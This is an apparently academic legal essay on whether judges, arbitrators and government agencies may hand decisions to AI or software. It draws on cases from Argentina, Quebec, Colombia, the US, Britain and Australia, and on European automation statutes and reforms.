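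The chamber's approach also detects carelessness rather than delegation, as Giammalva Bonfigli (2026) points out in *Copiar y pegar*. A judge who left everything to the chatbot but deleted its message would have escaped, while one who had worked out every argument and asked only for better prose could have had the judgment set aside because of one leftover line.

But the highest court said little about the chamber's best evidence, the chatbot's message. An appeal court can ordinarily presume that judges read what they sign. The message weakened that presumption for section IV, where the judge decided whether two central pieces of evidence were admissible. It suggested that he had not read the section carefully, even if it could not show who had chosen the outcome. The highest court instead addressed the more general worry that the chamber could not reconstruct the process.

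The ruling also left the duty of human control hard to enforce. The Superior Tribunal de Justicia del Chubut insisted that this control must be real, critical and complete before the judge rules, but held that appeal courts may not examine the judge's deliberation, where that control takes place. Enforcement therefore depends mainly on disciplinary proceedings. The chamber had sent the file to the highest court partly for that purpose, but a reprimand for the judge does not help a defendant whose case nobody considered. Río Negro's *Listo para copiar y pegar* raises the related question of what happens if the AI did influence the judge's reasoning or introduce a bias, which the ruling leaves open.

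There was a simpler way to deal with section IV. According to the judgment, the prosecution had "presented and reproduced" the video evidence, but the Cámara en lo Penal de Esquel recorded in a footnote to Zacchino's opinion that nobody had played the video at the trial. This factual error about disputed evidence appears in the stated reasons, so a court could assess its importance without knowing whether it came from the judge or the chatbot. The new members of the chamber should be able to consider it, because the defence had complained that the judge never saw the footage.

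Other Argentine courts have since taken positions that fit a reasons test. An appeal chamber in Morón, near Buenos Aires, found leftover chatbot text in a defence lawyer's appeal. According to Diario Judicial's *Podes usar IA y ganar el juicio igual*, it held that no rule makes a document void merely because its author used AI or failed to review the output. The comparison is limited because a lawyer has no power to decide the case. Perfil's *Cuando la IA dicta sentencia* reports that in 2026 the appeal chamber in Azul, also in Buenos Aires Province, annulled a family court's ruling because it relied on false citations. A reasons test can therefore lead a court to annul a ruling, provided that the AI's mistakes show in the text.

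### An award that rested on invented authorities

In a Quebec case, the mistakes were obvious. The decision-maker was an arbitrator, a private person the parties choose to settle their dispute. A company that runs a care home claimed about 1.2 million Canadian dollars from a public health authority for 23 months in which the home had places available but no residents. A national agreement gave care homes 90 days to submit a dispute in writing, and the company's association had taken almost three years. On 8 August 2025, after a half-day hearing, the arbitrator dismissed the claim because it was late.

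The company and its association asked the Quebec Superior Court to annul the award. Justice Martin Sheehan annulled it on 22 April 2026 in *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) c. Santé Québec* (2026).

Sheehan could not review the arbitrator's reasons in the ordinary way, because a Quebec court may not annul an award for weak reasons or a misunderstanding of the law. A court may annul an award if the arbitrator did not follow the agreed procedure, so the case depended on whether the arbitrator had decided the dispute himself.

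Sheehan reasoned that the parties had chosen this arbitrator from a list of ten and were entitled to a decision by him. Writing the reasons was part of deciding, because people who try to justify a first impression often discover that it was wrong. Arbitrators must also keep their deliberations secret, so they cannot discuss a case with outsiders while considering it. Sheehan concluded that an arbitrator may get help with research, translation or citations but must remain responsible for writing the decision.

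The proof came from the award, in which the arbitrator had supported his legal reasoning with one academic article, three court rulings and one earlier arbitration award. Nobody could find the article, and the four decisions did not exist. The reference numbers for the court rulings led to unrelated cases. The health authority objected that the court needed an expert to establish that AI had been used, but Sheehan held that AI use only had to be more likely than not. Since the arbitrator had relied on no other authorities, Sheehan found that he had delegated his authority and given up his role of reviewing the result.

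The arbitrator, Michel Jeanniot, disputes this. According to Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026), he told the trade publication Global Arbitration Review that he had written the award himself, based on his own assessment. He said he had then asked a legal AI tool to add supporting authorities, which he did not check.

If the arbitrator is right, he had decided the case before the AI contributed anything, and "delegated" is too strong a word. Invented authorities show that nobody checked the text, but not who chose the outcome. Even so, his account does little to save the award, because it would mean that he presented authorities as the basis for a conclusion he had reached without them. The Quebec Superior Court also found it reasonable to think that a proper check might have led him to reconsider, which would be true whichever version is correct.

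Sheehan did not hold that every use of AI invalidates an award. A court has to weigh how serious the breach was, whether it undermined the integrity of the procedure and how far it affected the award. An award might stand if the arbitrator used AI very little or only on a minor issue. Sheehan also left open what would happen on an ordinary appeal or in judicial review, where a court might uphold a correct or reasonable decision despite the flawed process.

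### Looking behind the secrecy of deliberation

Secrecy protected the judge in Chubut from questions about the tools he had used, but it counted against the arbitrator in Quebec, because someone who must deliberate in secret should not hand the deliberation to an outsider. Using a public chatbot may also expose confidential details of the case to the company that runs it.

The Quebec court did not say when it would lift the secrecy of deliberation, and it did not need to, since the invented authorities were plain to see. *You Couldn't Make it Up*, a commentary on the case in the Canadian law blog Administrative Law Matters, goes further and proposes that invented authorities or other visible signs of AI could justify lifting the secrecy. The decision-maker would then have to explain how they used the AI and disclose their prompts, so that the court could determine whether they had made the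 decision at all.

This is a sensible compromise. Judges would not face questions every time a losing party suspected AI, but a court with a concrete reason for doubt could ask instead of guessing. In Chubut, the chamber could have asked the trial judge what he had typed into the chatbot. If he had asked it to shorten a section he had already written, the matter might have ended there. But the proposal depends on visible signs of AI use, so it does not help when a ruling contains none.

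Other legal systems would treat the Quebec case differently. According to Mayer Brown, French law allows only natural persons to act as arbitrators, and a French court could annul an award if AI had in effect replaced the arbitrator. In England, the losing party would normally have to show a serious irregularity that caused substantial injustice. An award that cited invented authorities could therefore survive there if the outcome would clearly have been the same without them.

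### A judge's word and a premature draft in Colombia

In ruling T-323 of 2 August 2024, Colombia's Constitutional Court reviewed a case in which it had asked an appeal judge directly whether he had handed the decision to AI. A mother wanted her autistic son's health insurer to waive the charges for his therapy. The judge ruled in the child's favour and included in the judgment questions he had put to ChatGPT, with its answers.

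The judge told the Constitutional Court that he had consulted ChatGPT only after reaching his decision. Giammalva Bonfigli recounts that the Court accepted this and found that he had not delegated his judicial function. The Court also held that a decision would be invalid if no human judge had assessed the case, and warned that chatbots invent rulings and laws.

This process test depends on whether the judge reached a decision before consulting ChatGPT. The order matters because a judge who has already formed a view is harder to steer. But the Court had little evidence of the order beyond the judge's word, and any judge in the same position could say the same thing. The judge's openness let the parties see and challenge ChatGPT's answers, which is valuable in itself, but it does not show whether the decision came before the answers.

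Because the Court believed the judge, it did not have to decide what would have happened if he had consulted ChatGPT first. A rule invalidating every such decision would be too strict. Judges are supposed to listen to lawyers and read their clerks' memos before making up their minds, and a judge who critically examines an AI answer may still reach a personal decision.

Colombia's Supreme Court later dealt with a case in which defence lawyers found a draft judgment in the digital case file before the closing arguments. The draft sentenced their client, who was on trial for sexual offences against a child under 14, to 18 years in prison. It contained a transcript of testimony, an assessment of the evidence and a signature. The trial court said that someone had uploaded it by mistake and that it was not a final decision.

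According to the newspaper El Cronista, the Supreme Court found reasonable doubts about the judge's impartiality and moved the case to another judge, while keeping the earlier stages of the trial valid. It also found passages that showed the use of generative AI. It ruled that AI must not draft decisions that contain conclusions about guilt or replace a judge's assessment of the evidence. This ruling appears stricter than the Constitutional Court's approach, because it restricts drafting as well as deciding.

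However, the ruling depended mainly on prejudgment. The defendant would have had the same reason to fear that the closing arguments were pointless if the judge had written the whole draft without AI. Because the trial court had not yet issued a judgment, the Supreme Court did not decide whether an AI-written conviction issued at the proper time would be void.

### Two American cases that did not reach the question

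Litigants in the United States have made bolder allegations, but courts dismissed the two best-known cases without ruling on whether AI may make a decision.

T. Matthew Phillips was a party to family proceedings before Mari Parlade, a state judge in Nevada. He sued her in federal court, alleging that she had relied entirely on AI for a ruling. American judges have absolute immunity from lawsuits over their judicial acts. Phillips argued that a ruling by AI was not a judicial act, so she had lost that protection.

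The federal court dismissed the suit in Phillips v. Parlade on 12 August 2026. It held that issuing a ruling is a normal judicial function and that the ruling at issue concerned a case before Judge Parlade. Judicial immunity therefore applied even if Parlade had used AI as Phillips claimed. Berman, in *Absolute Judicial Immunity Applies Even IF a Judge's Decision Was "Wholly" Made by AI*, adds that nothing in the decision supports the claim that Parlade used AI at all. In a separate *Order to Show Cause*, the US District Court for the District of Nevada told Phillips to explain why it should not declare him a vexatious litigant, someone who abuses the courts with repeated lawsuits.

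Immunity protects a judge from being sued, but it does not protect the judge's decision from an appeal. The court did not decide whether a judgment made wholly by AI would be valid, so its ruling does not give judges permission to use AI in this way. FindLaw reports that the court also did not decide whether the suit was an improper attempt to have a federal trial court review a state court's judgment.

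In LaPaglia v. Valve, a customer of Valve, which runs the video game store Steam, tried to overturn an arbitration award against him, alleging that the arbitrator had used ChatGPT to write it. His evidence was circumstantial. The arbitrator had apparently talked about using ChatGPT to save time on a short article, and the award allegedly stated facts that neither side had presented. A federal court in California dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction in December 2025, so it did not decide whether the arbitrator had used AI, whether doing so would have exceeded his powers, or how much evidence a party needs. The Quebec court answered some of these questions four months later, but under Quebec law.

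### Why an AI draft differs from a law clerk's draft

In all of these cases, one could object that it is not obvious why an AI draft should be worse than a law clerk's. Judges sign drafts written by their clerks, and hardly anyone claims that this means clerks have taken over the courts.

Giammalva Bonfigli considers why a clerk's reasoning becomes the judge's own and a chatbot's does not, and finds each of the usual answers incomplete. A clerk holds a post in the court, must keep its secrets and can be disciplined, while a chatbot belongs to an outside company, but these differences do not explain why only the clerk's reasoning becomes the judge's. A clerk has also read the file, whereas a chatbot may invent facts or rulings, but clerks make mistakes too, and a judge can check either draft. Judges do not always supervise clerks more closely, since some sign their clerks' drafts unread and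 some could examine an AI draft carefully.

A more philosophical answer is that a clerk understands the case, while an AI system only produces plausible text. Giammalva Bonfigli replies that the law requires whoever signs the judgment to take responsibility for the reasoning and be able to defend it, but does not require the author of a draft to understand it. This seems right, because an academic's article can persuade a judge even if the academic has never heard of the case.

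He concludes that clerks work under arrangements that let others check the judge's control. The court knows who they are and what they worked on, and someone can ask them what the judge said about a draft. When a judge uses a chatbot privately, there is no such witness. A clerk who needs two days for a draft also limits how many drafts can reach the judge, while an AI system can produce a hundred in a morning.

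Comparing AI to clerks can make the rules for AI stricter as well as looser. The Quebec Superior Court accepted help from clerks only if the judge keeps control of writing the reasons. Chubut's code of criminal procedure forbids judges to delegate judicial functions to junior staff and makes the resulting acts invalid. Estefanía relied on this article when she voted to annul the robbery conviction, but the highest court did not discuss it in its reversal. If a judgment that a judge left to a clerk is invalid, one left to a chatbot should presumably be invalid too. The rule against delegation also applies to officials in government agencies, with more exceptions.

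A judge who signs a clerk's draft without reading it has not decided the case either. Courts have rarely investigated this, partly out of trust and partly because they had no practical way to find out, so their tolerance is a poor argument for accepting the same practice with AI.

### A flawless judgment that the judge signed unread

Suppose an AI system drafts a judgment that states the facts correctly, cites only real authorities, answers every argument and reaches a lawful result. The judge signs it without reading it. None of the courts discussed here has decided such a case, but their reasoning suggests the following results.

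| Court | If nothing reveals what happened | If the judge admits it |
|---|---|---|
| Esquel appeal chamber | The judgment stands | The judgment is void |
| Chubut's highest court | The judgment stands | The judge has breached a duty, but the fate of the judgment is uncertain |
| Quebec Superior Court (for an arbitration award) | The award stands | Uncertain: the breach is grave, but the award contains no errors |
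| Colombia's Constitutional Court | The judgment stands | The judgment is invalid |

The choice between a process test and a reasons test affects the outcome only if someone discovers the AI use. Without evidence of it, even a court that applies the process test has nothing to examine. So far, that evidence has mostly come from accidents, such as a leftover message or an invented ruling. Errors also exposed AI use in two US federal opinions that judges withdrew in 2025. As AI systems make fewer mistakes, such clues will become rarer, and courts that apply a reasons test will be less able to tell who made the decision.

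A defender of the reasons test could reply that handing the decision to AI does not matter, because the losing party has received a correct judgment and can appeal against it. A new hearing would take time and money, and in a criminal case it could force victims to testify again, only to produce the same result.

The reply is convincing for a bound decision. If an airline owes a passenger €250 and the judgment awards €250, the airline has lost only a judge's attention. But the reply fails for a discretionary decision. If a two-year prison sentence contains no legal error, that shows only that two years is within the lawful range. A judge who had read the file might have chosen 18 months, and the defendant was entitled to that judge's choice. A retrial might therefore produce a different result.

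The reasons test also assumes that the judge did the weighing. Appeal courts usually defer to trial judges on the credibility of witnesses and the length of a sentence because the trial judge heard and weighed the evidence. If nobody with authority weighed it, there is no good reason to defer, and an appeal court that upholds the sentence as "within the judge's discretion" is respecting a choice that no judge made. The American law professor Richard Re argues similarly, in a passage that the Quebec Superior Court quotes, that the deciding court must itself have put forward an acceptable justification, even if somebody else could supply one.

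A process test can work only if courts create evidence before a dispute arises. Giammalva Bonfigli proposes that judges record which AI tool they used, what they asked and what it answered. They would also have to check its output, tell the parties about it and declare that they adopt the reasoning as their own. A declaration does not prove that a judge read the draft, as Giammalva Bonfigli accepts, but it settles who is responsible if the judge did not. A judge who had not read the draft would also have to make a false statement, which more judges would hesitate to do than skip the reading and say nothing.

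A court's own software could log when the judge opened the file and the draft, and what the judge changed. The log would not be conclusive, since a judge could leave a file open without reading it. But it would record conduct rather than thoughts, so it would intrude less on deliberation than a demand for the judge's notes.

The objection from Chubut's highest court still partly applies here. Court administrators could use such logs to monitor judges, rank them by speed or put pressure on those who often reject the AI's drafts. To protect judges' independence, a court could keep the logs sealed, even from its own administrators, until a party shows a concrete sign that the judge did not decide the case. An independent panel could then review the records for that case only.

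If records show that a judge never opened the file or read the draft, a higher court should annul a discretionary decision even if its reasons are perfect. If the law allowed only one outcome and the judgment reached it, the higher court could reasonably let the judgment stand and leave the judge to the disciplinary authorities.

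## When the law allows an agency or a machine to decide

A tax office or an immigration department makes far more decisions than any court, usually in the name of a minister or agency head who never hears of most of them. The law allows this within limits that courts developed for human staff, long before anyone considered using software. Those limits now shape what an agency may leave to a machine.

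### The one who decides must hear

In 1933 the US Secretary of Agriculture set the maximum rates that agents at the Kansas City stockyards could charge for buying and selling livestock. The agents brought fifty lawsuits, alleging that the Secretary had signed the order without hearing or reading any of the evidence or arguments and knew the case only from conversations with his staff. An Acting Secretary had heard the oral argument but had not made the decision.

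In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), the US Supreme Court considered a statute that allowed the Secretary of Agriculture to set rates only after a "full hearing". Chief Justice Hughes compared this duty to a judge's and wrote that "the one who decides must hear." The government had argued that the power belonged to the department as a whole, so one official could examine the evidence and another could make the findings. Hughes replied that this would let an official who had heard none of the case overrule one who had heard all of it.

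Courts treated the Secretary's findings of fact as conclusive only because they assumed he had considered the evidence, much as appeal courts defer to trial judges. So evidence that supported the findings was not enough either.

The ruling still allowed an examiner to take the evidence, competent staff to sift and analyse it, and the parties to argue in writing. But the officer who made the findings had to consider and appraise the evidence behind them. Had the Secretary assigned the whole task to his assistant, the only question would have been whether the law allowed that delegation. The fault lay in separating the hearing from the decision. By this standard, an officer may use a program to sort 10,000 pages of testimony, but an officer who signs the program's proposed findings without appraising the evidence has not given the parties a hearing.

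The 1936 ruling only sent the case back so that the government would have to answer the allegations. It then emerged that the Secretary had looked at the record and read the briefs. In *Morgan v. United States* (1938), the US Supreme Court still held the order void, because the officials who had argued the case against the agents had also prepared the findings, and the agents had no chance to respond to the findings. A decision-maker's personal attention is therefore not enough if he receives decisive material without the parties' knowledge.

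When the dispute returned in 1941, the Court added that nobody should have questioned the Secretary about how he reached his conclusions, just as nobody may question a judge. American courts have since allowed such questions mainly where there is strong evidence of bad faith. Officials must still consider the evidence, but, as in Chubut, a party can rarely prove that they did not.

The *Morgan* rule also has a limited scope. Hughes distinguished rate-setting, which required evidence and findings, from ordinary executive action. Most of what a government department does is of the second kind.

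### Officials who act as the minister

British law generally allows civil servants to make ordinary departmental decisions on a minister's behalf. In *Carltona* (1943), a company challenged the wartime requisition of its factory because a civil servant, not the minister, had made the decision. The Court of Appeal upheld the requisition because ministers have too many functions to perform them all personally, and they answer to Parliament for what their officials do.

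When an official decides on a minister's behalf, the courts treat the official as the minister's alter ego, according to a seminar on government powers by the barristers' chambers Francis Taylor Building (2020). The decision is constitutionally the minister's own. Strictly speaking, this is not delegation, so the minister needs no statute that permits delegation.

Some powers must be exercised by a minister personally. In 1973 the British government interned Gerry Adams, later the leader of Sinn Féin, under an order signed by a junior minister. The UK Supreme Court held in 2020 that the Secretary of State had to consider the matter personally, and it quashed Adams's convictions for trying to escape. According to Daly's *Escape from Carltona?*, one reason was that the power concerned whether a person should stay in custody, quite possibly indefinitely.

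The Australian case *Davis* (2023) shows how staff can take over a minister's personal power without signing anything. The immigration minister could replace a tribunal's ruling with one more favourable to the applicant. According to Administrative Law Matters, officials screened requests for the minister to do so, and some never reached the minister. The High Court of Australia held that the officials had exceeded their power. They had been instructed to look for "unique or exceptional" circumstances, which in effect made them judge the public interest, a question the statute reserved for the minister.

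The ruling matters for AI systems that sort cases. A program can flag files for closer attention without taking over an official's power to decide, as long as the official still decides every case. But if the program removes files it classifies as hopeless, it has decided those cases, even if the official reviews the rest carefully.

The *Carltona* doctrine may not allow software to act as a minister's alter ego. Illingworth, in *Medieval institutions*, foresaw difficulties for the doctrine when algorithms make, or help to make, decisions in a minister's name. Sales (2025), a justice of the UK Supreme Court, argues in *AI and Public Law* that *Carltona* cannot be assumed to extend to automated systems, and that a statutory power to delegate to a person cannot be assumed to include a power to delegate to a machine. Sales adds that the legislators who conferred these powers often never considered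 automation. An agency should therefore ask whether it has the legal power to decide this way before it asks whether the system is accurate.

Parliament has sometimes answered that question. The Social Security Act 1998 allows a computer to make decisions that belong to the Secretary of State if an officer is responsible for its operation. This wording would have been largely unnecessary if *Carltona* already covered computers, which supports Sales's caution.

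### Rules that close an official's mind

An official who has the power to choose must not apply a fixed rule and refuse to consider exceptions. English law calls this fettering a discretion.

In the leading case, British Oxygen applied for an investment grant for gas cylinders that had cost it more than £4 million in total, or about £20 each. The ministry refused because its policy was to pay nothing for items that cost less than £25 each, and the House of Lords upheld the refusal in 1970. Under the ruling, an authority that handles many applications may adopt a policy so precise that it resembles a rule, as long as it will listen to anyone with something new to say.

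A decision-maker can also give up a choice by following somebody else's. Also in 1970, an English court quashed a planning minister's refusal to allow gravel extraction on farmland because his policy was to refuse such applications whenever the agriculture minister objected, which left the decision to the wrong minister. In 1921 a court struck down a cinema licence condition that banned any film without a certificate from the film industry's own board of censors. In 1925 a court accepted a similar condition because the council that imposed it had kept the power to permit a film that the board had rejected.

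Software that recommends outcomes can raise either problem. The legal researchers Maxwell and Tomlinson argue that the usual concerns about policies apply equally when an agency encodes its policy in an algorithm. A model bought from a company also resembles the board of censors, because an official might automatically adopt the verdict of an outside body that has no public authority.

The 1925 case suggests that a power to override the recommendation may be enough to make such a system lawful. But that case was about the wording of a licence condition. If a manager discourages officials from using their power to override a system, their discretion is fettered in practice. Sales therefore asks for more than a formal power. His test resembles the EU data protection authorities' demand for meaningful human involvement, but officials should also be able to show that they considered all the relevant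 data.

Sales also acknowledges the case for automation. Courts increasingly value consistent policies, and sometimes hold the state to the policy it has announced. A program can compare a new application with 50,000 earlier ones, which no human official can do. But Sales considers AI poorly suited, for now, to decisions that depend on whether someone is "of good character" or poses a danger to the community. That judgment may soon be out of date. His more durable reason for caution is that someone may always present a relevant circumstance that nobody designed the system to handle.

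### Whether a machine's output is a decision

A government can also use the absence of a human decision to its advantage. Mr Pintarich, an Australian taxpayer, owed tax and interest. The tax office told him in a computer-generated letter that a payment of about 839,000 Australian dollars by a certain date would include the interest. He borrowed the money and paid. The office then demanded more interest, because the official who had entered the details into a template had not decided to waive it.

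In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Federal Court of Australia ruled two to one for the tax office. The majority held that a decision needs both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward act that expresses it. The tax office's letter was an outward act, but no official had reached the conclusion it contained. Justice Kerr dissented, arguing that the legal meaning of "decision" had to adapt to automation and that people must be able to rely on what an agency tells them.

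The dissent makes the stronger practical argument. Requiring a human mental process for every decision is meant to protect people from machines, but it can leave them with less protection. An agency that automates its letters can disown the ones it regrets, and recipients cannot know whether anyone thought about a given letter.

Several Australian statutes avoid the problem by treating a computer program's decisions as those of an office-holder. Under the Social Security (Administration) Act 1999, the head of the department may arrange for a program to make decisions, which the law treats as the department head's own. The Migration Act 1958 does much the same for the minister's decisions. It also allows the minister to substitute a more favourable decision if the program was not working correctly.

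Austria's Constitutional Court reached a similar result in 1987 by interpreting the constitution. It held that an administrative decision need not originate in any particular person's thoughts, but the authority named on the decision must actually have caused it and must be able to exert "decisive influence" over the automated process. A 1980 ruling describes two ways to achieve this. An official can approve each printout, or the authority can approve a program that leaves its operators no choice. With the second method, the authority decides in advance for every case the program will handle.

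### Deciding in advance

Approving a program instead of each result works well if the authority can foresee what the program will do. European legal systems differ on which decisions an authority can settle beforehand.

| Country | Who permits full automation | Discretionary decisions | What stays with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany (general rule) | A legal provision for the field | Excluded | Any decision that involves a choice |
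| France | A general statute | Possible, if the agency fixes the criteria in advance | Control of the algorithm and the decision on a complaint |
| Italy (2019 rulings) | The courts accept it under conditions | Possible | The ability to check, confirm or reject the result |
| Austria (bill of 2026) | A regulation or a special law | Sometimes possible | Approval of the system, spot checks, a new decision after an objection |

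Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, allows full automation only if a legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of assessment, meaning room to apply a vague legal term in a way that courts will respect. Guckelberger (2024), in *Algorithmenbasierte Verwaltungsentscheidungen*, calls the 2016 law that introduced the section a turning point and notes that most German states have since adopted the section.

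Tax and social security law have their own provisions, which allow full automation unless something about the case calls for an official. Taxpayers can send their return to an official by writing an explanation in its free-text field. This safeguard takes little effort and works before the decision goes out.

The French Constitutional Council took a different approach in decision 2018-765 DC, upholding a data protection law that allowed agencies to base individual decisions entirely on an algorithm. Opponents said this gave up the agencies' power to assess each case. The Council upheld the law because the algorithm would only apply rules and criteria that the agency had defined beforehand. The agency also had to tell people about the algorithm, explain in detail how it had treated their case and consider any complaint without relying on the algorithm alone. It could not use an algorithm as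 the sole basis of a decision if explaining how the algorithm worked would reveal a protected secret.

The Council also barred agencies from basing a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the agency's control and approval, a limit that has become more important since. A model that an agency trains, tests and then freezes would probably satisfy it. But freezing a model does not make its criteria explicit, and an agency that cannot say how the model weighed someone's circumstances would still fail the duty to explain.

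In Italy, the disputes arose after the education ministry used an algorithm to assign teachers to posts across the country. Some teachers were sent far from home while others with lower rankings got the places they wanted, and nobody could explain why. In April 2019 the Council of State, the highest administrative court, held that the algorithm had to be knowable to the people affected and fully open to review by a judge. The court still described automation as suited to decisions that involve no discretion.

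The same court went further in December 2019, seeing no reason in principle to limit algorithms to bound decisions. But it ruled that an algorithm may not be the only basis for a decision, and that the process must include a human contribution capable of checking, confirming or rejecting the result. The Italian rule therefore allows algorithms in more kinds of decision than the German one but requires more human involvement when they are used. It does not clearly require an official to examine every case, since a person can be capable of correcting a result without having looked at it.

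The German line is the easiest to apply, but it depends on knowing where discretion begins. A housing office with discretion over who receives a flat could adopt a points system that determines every case. Each decision would then look bound, although the office made the real choice when it set the points. On the French view, this is a legitimate way to use discretion. Under the English rule on fettering, it would be acceptable only if an applicant with an unusual problem could still persuade somebody to depart from the points.

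### Reforms since 2025

Austria is considering one of the broadest reforms. Under its general law on administrative procedure, an official must approve every written decision, even when a computer produces thousands of them, and a decision without that approval has no legal effect. The government's *Erläuterungen* (explanatory notes) to a June 2026 bill describe a new section 18a that would drop this requirement for designated types of case.

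The highest authority in a field would designate by regulation the types of case that can be automated, or the deciding authority could do so if the higher one had not. Each type must suit automation, which will usually mean that it has many cases and clear rules. Cases that involve discretion could still qualify, because an authority might settle in advance how it will use that discretion.

For rule-based software, an official's approval of the system could be enough. Machine learning would need more, because its results are harder to predict and may rest on factors outside the law. The authority would have to understand the system well enough to predict its results, document a test phase, be able to interrupt the process, and have officials check samples. The system normally could not keep changing how it decides while in use.

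The notes also define a decision as fully automated if no official checks and confirms its content before it goes out, even if officials carry out spot checks. This definition would be useful elsewhere. A machine-written draft remains a human decision if an official examines its content comprehensively and then confirms it, so quickly clicking "approve" would not be enough.

The digital rights group epicenter.works, a critic of the bill, accepts in an open letter that full automation can make sense for clearly defined, low-risk, rule-based mass procedures, but objects that the bill treats large language models much like rule-based software. *No Human Required*, also by epicenter.works, adds that the bill does not exclude asylum or social assistance, and that bodies as small as Austria's 2,092 municipalities could end up with the power to designate cases. The Austrian bar, ÖRAK, wants a human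 to have final responsibility, whereas the draft it reviewed attributed the decision only to "the authority".

The complaint about municipalities is strong. Village councils can judge whether dog licences suit automation, but few could tell whether a supplier's test of a language model proves anything. The claim that nobody can exert decisive influence over a language model is less certain, because an authority could limit the model to reading documents and use fixed rules to decide the outcome.

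epicenter.works also cites a British asylum case from July 2026. A tribunal judge found that the Home Office had refused a woman's claim by relying on a policy document that appears never to have existed, and suspected an AI hallucination. If the judge was right, the case shows the danger of unchecked text, but it is weak evidence about full automation. British officials decide asylum claims on the Home Secretary's behalf, so the failure may well have happened with a human nominally in charge.

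The Austrian parliament was due to debate the bill in the autumn and winter of 2026. Germany may move in the same direction. According to the trade association Bitkom, the German government promises a legal basis for fully automated administrative acts in its federal modernisation agenda (*Modernisierungsagenda*) of October 2025. The government presents the agenda as a declaration of intent and aims to automate standard tasks wherever possible. The reach of the eventual law will depend largely on whether it still excludes discretionary decisions.

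Italy's Law 132 of September 2025 allows public bodies to use AI only to support their decisions, and makes the person who decides solely responsible for the result. In courts, it reserves to judges all decisions about how to interpret the law, assess facts and evidence, and rule on the case.

Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed data protection law's general restriction on solely automated decisions but kept stricter rules for sensitive data. People can still ask for human intervention and contest the result. An agency also needs a legal power to decide by machine, which the Act does not supply, so Sales's question about *Carltona* remains. In Australia, from 10 December 2026, organisations and federal agencies that use personal information in certain automated decisions must say so in their privacy policies, but this requirement does not settle who may decide.

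### When a regulator receives a recommended fine

Regulators clearly have to use discretion when they set fines. Suppose software recommends a fine for a cartel, and a competition authority's board has to vote on it. The authority's use of the tool can fall outside the AI Act's category for courts, but its own statute still makes the board responsible for the decision.

The European Commission's guidelines on cartel fines combine calculation with judgment. The Commission takes up to 30% of the company's annual sales of the product and multiplies it by the number of years the company took part in the cartel. It then adds 15% to 25% of annual sales as a deterrent and adjusts the total for aggravating or mitigating circumstances. For a company with annual sales of €50 million that took part for four years, the basic amount is €50 million if both percentages are 20%, and €37.5 million if both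 are 15%. Software can do this arithmetic, but the €12.5 million difference comes from a judgment about how serious the cartel was.

Data protection authorities face a similar choice when they set fines. The GDPR requires them to consider the gravity and duration of the infringement, whether it was intentional, and what the company did to limit the harm, among other factors. It sets a maximum fine but no formula for calculating the amount.

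Under the *Morgan* rule, staff or software could organise such a board's file, calculate turnover, find comparable cases and draft the text. The board would have to weigh the evidence on the points the company disputes, consider the company's defence, and decide for itself how serious the conduct was and whether the fine is proportionate. It would not have to read every email that the investigators seized, but a summary that omits the defence would not be enough, however long the board studied it.

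Board members also need to know enough about the tool to judge its advice. Sales says courts should expect a human decision-maker to have considered, among other things, whether the inputs have a justifiable link to the purpose of the decision, how accurate the system is in live use, and which relevant factors it leaves out. A model trained on earlier fines may recommend lower fines for companies with expensive lawyers. If the board adopts the model's figure, it may unknowingly take an irrelevant consideration into account.

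If the tool's recommendation adds anything to the case, the company should have a chance to answer it. For example, when a tool derives a fine from 200 earlier decisions, the company may be able to show that the ten most similar cases involved cartels that lasted longer. The 1938 *Morgan* ruling supports this, because the decisive findings in that case came from officials whose proposals the other side had never seen.

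The board also needs to consider the reasons for its decision. In 1994 the EU's Court of Justice annulled fines that the European Commission had imposed on producers of PVC plastic. The commissioners decide as a body, and the Court held that they must adopt the statement of reasons together with the outcome. Afterwards, staff may correct only spelling and grammar. The Commission would break this rule if it voted on the amount of a fine and left AI to write the reasons later. National authorities follow their own procedural law, but Sales notes that British courts also distrust reasons that a public body supplies after its decision.

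The PVC producers gained little, because the Commission adopted a new decision in the same year with largely the same fines. But they were entitled to a second decision by the proper body, and no one could know beforehand that it would match the first. Some boards might overlook this and conclude that personal deliberation is a burdensome formality.

### Human review after the decision

If an agency decides by machine, the law can give anyone who asks a later decision by a human. The Austrian bill contains a strong version of this right. An objection to a fully automated decision cancels it, even if the person objecting shows no error, and an official must then decide the case again from the start.

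Giving a full human decision to anyone who objects is much better than having an official merely look for mistakes in the machine's result. It also lets officials spend their time on disputed cases, since most people who receive the tax refund they expected have no reason to object.

But the protection helps only people who object. If a system wrongly refuses 500 applications and one in five of these applicants objects, 400 people still go without what the law owes them, even if officials correct all 100 contested cases. People who misunderstand a letter, or cannot tell that the system ignored a document, will probably not object. epicenter.works points out that under the Austrian bill people would have two weeks to object, while the authority could cancel or change its own decision for two months.

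Australia's Robodebt scheme shows that later review can fail to stop an unlawful method. Between 2015 and 2019, the government used an automated method to claim that welfare recipients owed it money. The method averaged each person's annual income across the year, although benefits depended on their income in each fortnight. Tribunal members repeatedly rejected debts calculated this way. The department accepted each ruling without appealing but kept using the method. By the time it stopped, the scheme had raised unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people.

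Robodebt also shows that a statute treating a computer's output as an official's decision settles who decided, but cannot make an unlawful calculation lawful. A faulty program repeats its mistake in every similar case, so review needs a way to apply a successful objection in one case to all the others. Sales observes that England's Administrative Court has no formal process for examining such cases as a group. He suggests pilot cases, more flexible deadlines, and requiring the authority to explain its system when there are signs of a wider problem.

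Review afterwards is therefore a reasonable substitute where the law fixes the outcome, a mistake does little harm before someone corrects it, and people can see what went wrong. It is a poor substitute in decisions to remove a child from a family or refuse asylum, because the first decision can do damage that no later ruling will undo, and the people affected are often the least able to object.

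### Consent and the AI arbitrator

Arbitrators get their power from the parties' consent, so arbitration is the most promising place to ask whether people can agree to let AI decide.

The American Arbitration Association introduced an AI arbitrator in November 2025 for construction disputes that the parties argue entirely in writing. Its developers trained it on more than 1,500 earlier construction awards. Both parties must agree to use it. The system summarises their claims and evidence and lets each side confirm that the summary is accurate. It then analyses the dispute and drafts an award. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, changes it where necessary, and signs and issues the award.

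Despite its name, the AI arbitrator is decision support, because the parties consent to a machine's analysis and first draft but a person still makes the binding award. Their consent solves part of the problem that led the Quebec court to annul an arbitrator's award, since parties who chose AI drafting cannot complain that it was secret. The human arbitrator must still decide, and signing the draft unread would deny the parties the review they agreed to.

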